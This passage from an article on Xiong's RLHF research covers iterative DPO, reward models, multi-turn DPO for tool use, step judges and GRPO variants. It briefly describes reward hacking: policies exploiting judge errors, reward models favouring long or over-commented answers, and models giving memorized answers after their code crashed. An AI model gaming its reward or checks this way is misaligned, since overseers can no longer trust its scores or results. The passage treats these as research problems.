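The choice of reward model mattered at least as much. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM, the AlpacaEval-2 score fell to 20.7, below the offline baseline. UltraRM was more biased towards long responses (the average correlation between length and reward was 0.19, against 0.06 for the original model) and worse at judging reasoning. It sometimes gave higher scores to code with many comments that people found useless.

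Even with the better reward model, the responses were much longer than before RLHF. The team tried subtracting 0.001 points from the reward for each character, or one point per 1,000 characters. The average length on Arena-Hard fell from 656 to 382, and both coding scores rose above the supervised baseline. But the Arena-Hard score dropped by seven points. Dong and colleagues suspected that this benchmark, which had no correction for length, gives long answers higher scores.

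They also warned that small models can overfit to benchmarks, so that a high score overstates what the model can do. Another version scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval-2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but its academic scores fell significantly. They chose the released model by having people read its answers to random prompts. Changing only the GPT-4 judge's settings raised the released model's AlpacaEval-2 score from 31.3 to 37.2. Their sample answers show more headings, lists and bold text after training, which they considered a key reason for the higher win rates.

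### Was he among the first?

On his homepage, Xiong calls his studies "the first line of works" to show the advantage of iterative preference learning over offline methods. Anthropic and Meta had already described collecting new human comparisons about once a week and retraining their models, but they used PPO, so Xiong's claim is about direct methods such as DPO.

Xiong was among the first to have this idea, but others had it at almost the same time. In December 2023, Xu, Lee and colleagues introduced a rival to DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, found that repeated rounds improved it, and extended DPO to "Iterative DPO" in the same way. A month later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) put Llama 2 70B through three rounds of iterative DPO in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Xiong's paper names as concurrent work. The model judged its own responses, and it overtook Claude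 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Xiong's claim to being first is strongest for the theory, since neither group set out to prove how many comparisons an exploring learner needs.

The self-rewarding approach also raised a problem that applies to Xiong's recipe. If the judge doesn't improve along with the model, its feedback stops being informative and the model begins to exploit the judge's errors, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). "Meta-rewarding" responds to this by training the model to judge better as well as answer better. *RLHF Workflow* kept the same reward model for all three rounds. In his slides, Xiong classifies PPO with a fixed learned reward as offline learning because it collects no new information about what people want. By that standard, his open recipe is offline too, although it keeps generating new responses.

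*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a more recent theory paper, analyses a loop with no outside judge. A response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it, so responses that were already likely become more likely. The loop also resets the reference to the current model every round, a step Xiong and colleagues had avoided.

### The preference signal

Xiong's published views on alignment are mostly about measurement. In his slides, he calls reward hacking a "fundamental issue" and "how to model the preference signal" the "central problem". He adds that the best reward models agree with human choices only about 75% of the time, and that people agree with one another only about 70% of the time. His 2023 paper recommends early stopping and thorough validation, among other safeguards, but in his later work he mainly looks for better ways to describe what people want.

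One weakness is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three users rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself.

With Ye and others, Xiong replaced the score with a *general preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. RLHF then becomes a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the preferred response and subject to a KL penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, as in his HKUST work on games. In the example, if the starting model gives all three answers equal probability, so does the equilibrium. With a small penalty and enough data, people should prefer the resulting policy's responses to those of any other policy at least about half the time. If the Bradley–Terry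 model does hold, the game reduces to the original objective. In *RLHF Workflow*, a preference model of this kind scored 94.7% on judging reasoning, against 86.4% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. The team still used the Bradley–Terry model for training, because ranking many responses in pairs takes far more computation and a length penalty is easier to add to a single score.

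A single reward score also hides conflicts between goals, so Wang and Xiong built a multi-objective reward model that scores qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity separately. A "gating network" uses the prompt to set how much each score counts. For example, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety would total 0.78 if a cooking question gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.42 if a medical question reversed the weights. Xiong reports that the model approached the performance of the much larger Nemotron-4 340B. A related project with Wang lets users set the balance themselves, so one model can give two people different answers to the same question.

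## What did he do with industry laboratories, and how did his subject change?

In May 2024, the month *RLHF Workflow* appeared, Xiong became a student researcher at Google DeepMind. On his homepage, he describes the role as full-time or 20% part-time, alongside his doctorate. He worked on *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) as an intern there, according to a footnote in the paper. His co-authors included Tianqi Liu, whose RSO method he had tested the year before, and Chengshuai Shi from the bandit papers. Six of the co-authors also worked with him on *RRM*, a 2024 paper about reward hacking listed by dblp.

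The evidence that Xiong worked at Meta is the byline of *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which lists his affiliations as UIUC and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The paper doesn't give dates or a job title, but he was still a doctoral student, so the position was most likely an internship.

His link to Salesforce looks like co-authorship only. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, by Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), has seven Salesforce authors, but Xiong gave UIUC as his affiliation, with no note of an internship. He had also given UIUC on *RLHF Workflow*, and his 2024 CV lists no Salesforce post. The connection probably came through Hanze Dong. After Dong moved to Microsoft Research, Xiong wrote *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) with him and two other Microsoft researchers, again giving UIUC as his affiliation.

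Xiong probably joined OpenAI between December 2025 and June 2026. In December 2025, a profile on the ScaleML website still listed him as a final-year doctoral student.

### Training a model that can run code

In the Google project, a language model solves mathematics problems using Python. In each of up to six rounds, it reasons, writes a short program and reads the output. Xiong's earlier RLHF papers treated a chatbot's answer as a single action in a bandit problem. Here each program affects what the model sees next, so Xiong and colleagues used a Markov decision process, as he had at HKUST.

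A program now judged the solutions, instead of people or a reward model. The language model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the program compared their final answers with the known one. It then paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one for DPO. This is a *verifiable reward*, though still expressed as a preference.

Ordinary DPO has a flaw in this setting, because a solution now contains text that the model didn't write. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the model's two turns in a correct solution by 0.3 and 0.2, but lowered that of a long Python printout between them by 1. Ordinary DPO adds all three changes and gets −0.5, as if the model had become less likely to solve the problem this way. It would also train the model to predict the printout. Multi-turn DPO excludes the printout from the loss and gets 0.5.

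Xiong and colleagues derived this rule by working backwards from the last turn. For the best policy,

reward = η × (sum of log[π/π₀] over the model's own turns) + a term for the problem + luck.

The term for the problem cancels, as in ordinary DPO. The "luck" term is how much better or worse the tool's replies were than the model could expect when it wrote the code. It is zero if the same code always gives the same output. A person's replies are unpredictable, so in conversation the luck term remains and multi-turn DPO would no longer lead to the best policy. Xiong and colleagues suggested training a separate model to estimate this term, but left that to future work.

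They tested the method on four small open models that they had already fine-tuned to use Python. The training set had 60,000 problems, split over three rounds. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems:

| Model | Before | RAFT | Ordinary iterative DPO | Multi-turn iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 46.1 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 46.4 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
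| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Leaving out the tool's messages added between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The gains were modest but appeared for all four models, and again on the easier GSM8K test. RAFT came last among the trained versions each time, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to its not using the wrong solutions.

In 2023 Xiong had kept the reference model fixed so that the KL penalty wouldn't weaken, but these experiments also showed that updating the reference after every round gave the best results. Gemma-1.1-7B scored 51.2 on MATH with an updated reference and 48.0 with a fixed one. A correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the model close to a fixed reference. Xiong and colleagues noted, however, that a stronger penalty helps the model keep its other abilities.

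Flawed solutions can still pass an answer check. The models sometimes gave a memorized answer even though their code had just crashed. Xiong and colleagues deleted such solutions, but a correct answer can also follow from faulty reasoning that produces no error message.

### Judging each step

At Meta, he worked on a judge that looks for mistakes in the reasoning itself. Earlier models of this kind, called process reward models, usually label each step good or bad without explaining why. StepWiser writes out an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained it in three stages:

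1. They taught a model to divide its solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation. Splitting at blank lines had often separated an equation from its explanation. The new method cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.
2. From the end of each chunk, the model completed the solution 16 times. The share of correct answers shows how promising the solution is at that point.
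3. The judge received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched a label based on those completions, and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

Xiong and colleagues got better results from labels that track how each chunk changes the success rate than from the simplest label, under which a chunk is good if any completion from it succeeds. If 12 of 16 completions succeed before a chunk and only 6 after it, the chunk has halved the chance of success but still counts as good under the simplest label. One version of the better labels, for the 7B model, marks a chunk as bad if the success rate falls to 70% of its previous value or less.

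They tested the judges on ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a solution, as marked by people. A high score requires a judge both to find errors and to leave correct solutions alone. The following scores all use the relative labels just described:

| Training of the judge | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, verdict only | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Imitation, with analysis | 23.1 | – |
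| RL, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| RL, with analysis (StepWiser) | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, without balanced data | – | 47.9 |

For the small model, nearly all of the improvement came from RL. Writing an analysis mattered much more for the 7B model, which reasons better. The training data also needed equal numbers of good and bad steps, because otherwise the judge learned to approve most steps. The best version, which used a slightly different label, scored 61.9, compared with 43.9 for RL-TANGO, a judge of similar size that learned only from final answers.

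The practical gains were smaller. Xiong and colleagues had the judge check each chunk while the 7B model was solving a problem, and let the model rewrite a rejected chunk up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3%, but a judge trained without RL that gave only a verdict reached 61.3%. The model also discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept, not counting the judge's analyses. When they used StepWiser to choose correct solutions for training a model, accuracy reached 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they checked only the final answer.

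Labelling the steps for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics cards, and training the judge took another five days. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models that reason at length before answering. Those models' solutions can run to more than 150 steps when split at blank lines.

### What makes GRPO work?

GRPO became the default algorithm for training reasoning models after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. Xiong and colleagues asked in April 2025 whether it deserved that status. GRPO needs no critic, unlike PPO. It samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each one an "advantage":

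(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of four responses is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, so training makes the correct response more likely and the wrong ones less likely. RAFT instead trains the model to imitate only the correct response.

Xiong and colleagues compared the two with PPO, iterative DPO and Reinforce, a classic algorithm that pushes correct responses up and wrong ones down without comparing them within a group. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for the fact that the model changes while it is still learning from a batch of its older responses. It weights each token by how much the token's probability has changed, up to a cap. All the methods trained on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with these average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

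| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. Iterative DPO, which Xiong had promoted a year earlier, was the weakest method tested on Qwen. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then slowed because a model trained only on its correct answers soon settles on a few ways of solving problems. Training on wrong answers as well helps keep its responses varied.

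But some wrong answers harm training. When Xiong and colleagues changed one part of Reinforce at a time on the LLaMA model, the largest gain came from dropping problems where every response was wrong. These responses show what to avoid but include no example of what to do instead. GRPO drops such problems automatically, since every response's reward equals the group's average and its advantage is therefore zero. Dropping problems with only correct responses helped little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it drops problems with only wrong responses.

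The filter may not be the full explanation. Subtracting the group's average also removes the effect of problems with only wrong responses, but when they added this step alone to Reinforce, the reward didn't improve and training became less stable.

Reinforce-Rej makes the filter explicit by dropping every problem whose responses are all correct or all wrong and training on the rest with plain Reinforce. Its scores are too close to GRPO's to call it better, but it kept the model closer to its starting point than GRPO did.

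The case for RAFT also depends on the task. In the StepWiser experiments a few months later, a judge trained to imitate successful analyses from a fixed dataset did worse than one trained on verdicts alone. That was a single round of imitation, though, whereas RAFT keeps generating new responses.

### Spending more samples on hard problems

Six months after proposing Reinforce-Rej, Xiong argued that filters of this kind throw away too much. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance that four samples are all wrong is 0.9⁴, or 66%. When that happens, GRPO gets no training signal from the problem, and a filter discards it. The chance that all samples are wrong is still 43% with eight samples (the *Reinforce-Ada* paper gives 19%, an arithmetic slip), but only 3% with 32.

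Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems in one attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. Generating hundreds of responses to every problem would take too much computation, so Reinforce-Ada gives more attempts to the harder ones.

If p is the model's success rate on a problem, standard RL maximizes the average of p, while Reinforce-Ada maximizes the average of log p. An improvement from 10% to 20% then counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The training update therefore weights each problem by 1/p. If all the sampled responses fail, there is no learning signal for the weight to scale, so the method also has to find some correct responses.

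One variant, Reinforce-Ada-Est, estimates a problem's success rate, p, before sampling. It does this either from earlier attempts, giving older ones less weight, or with a small additional network. It then draws samples in proportion to 1/√p, so a problem with a 4% success rate gets four times as many as one with a 64% rate. The update supplies another factor of 1/√p, which brings the total weight to 1/p. When Xiong and colleagues used sampling alone to supply the full 1/p, the hardest problems used up too much of the sampling budget.

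Reinforce-Ada-Seq samples in rounds and stops sampling a problem once it has enough correct responses, so it doesn't need an estimate. At a 10% success rate, the first correct response takes ten attempts on average, so hard problems automatically get more attempts. The "balanced" version also requires enough wrong responses. In the main experiments, the limit was 32 attempts per problem. The algorithm kept four of these for the update, if possible two correct and two wrong, but used all of them to calculate the success rate. According to the paper's credits, Xiong came up with this sampling scheme and developed it with Chenlu Ye. It borrows from bandit algorithms that gradually eliminate options, the subject he had started with as an undergraduate.

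The following scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems, with the time per training step relative to GRPO with four samples:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 samples | 45.3 | 1.0 | 53.3 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 47.3 | – | – | – |
| Est | 46.5 | 1.3 | 53.7 | 1.6 |
| Seq, correct only | 46.1 | 2.2 | 54.2 | 1.4 |
| Seq, balanced | 47.6 | 2.8 | 54.6 | 1.6 |

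The balanced version beat four-sample GRPO by 2.3 points on the smaller model, 1.3 on the larger, and just over a point on two other models. It slightly outscored 16-sample GRPO while generating only about 8 to 10 samples per problem. DAPO, which discards uninformative groups and samples new problems to replace them, scored 45.9 on the smaller model. This result supports the argument that searching for a signal works better than filtering, though the differences are small.

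It is less clear whether the method saves time. Xiong and colleagues report that it learns up to twice as fast as GRPO, but their reward curves are plotted against training steps. On the 1.5B model, a balanced step took 2.8 times as long, which would more than cancel a twofold gain. They gave no step time for GRPO with 16 samples, the fairest comparison. Part of the delay comes from their code, which waits for the slowest response in each round. The extra time is proportionally smaller for the 7B model, because the update takes up more of each step and the model soon gets most problems right.

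When they trained only on problems that the model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts, the balanced version's advantage over GRPO grew to 3.6 points on the 1.5B model and 2.6 on the 7B. But both methods scored lower than they had with the original mix, so using only hard problems isn't the best way to train.

These runs used no KL penalty. In two years Xiong had gone from a fixed reference model to a moving one, and then to none. The penalty had been central to his theory of RLHF, where the reward was only an estimate. Once a program checked the answers, he worried more that the model would run out of things to learn from.

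Work by other researchers supports the idea that small groups miss useful signals. In a study that appeared at about the same time, Jian Hu and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem to as many as 512 and also found that performance improved. Researchers were still working on how to divide up the samples in 2026, when *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* cited a new paper on that question, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*.
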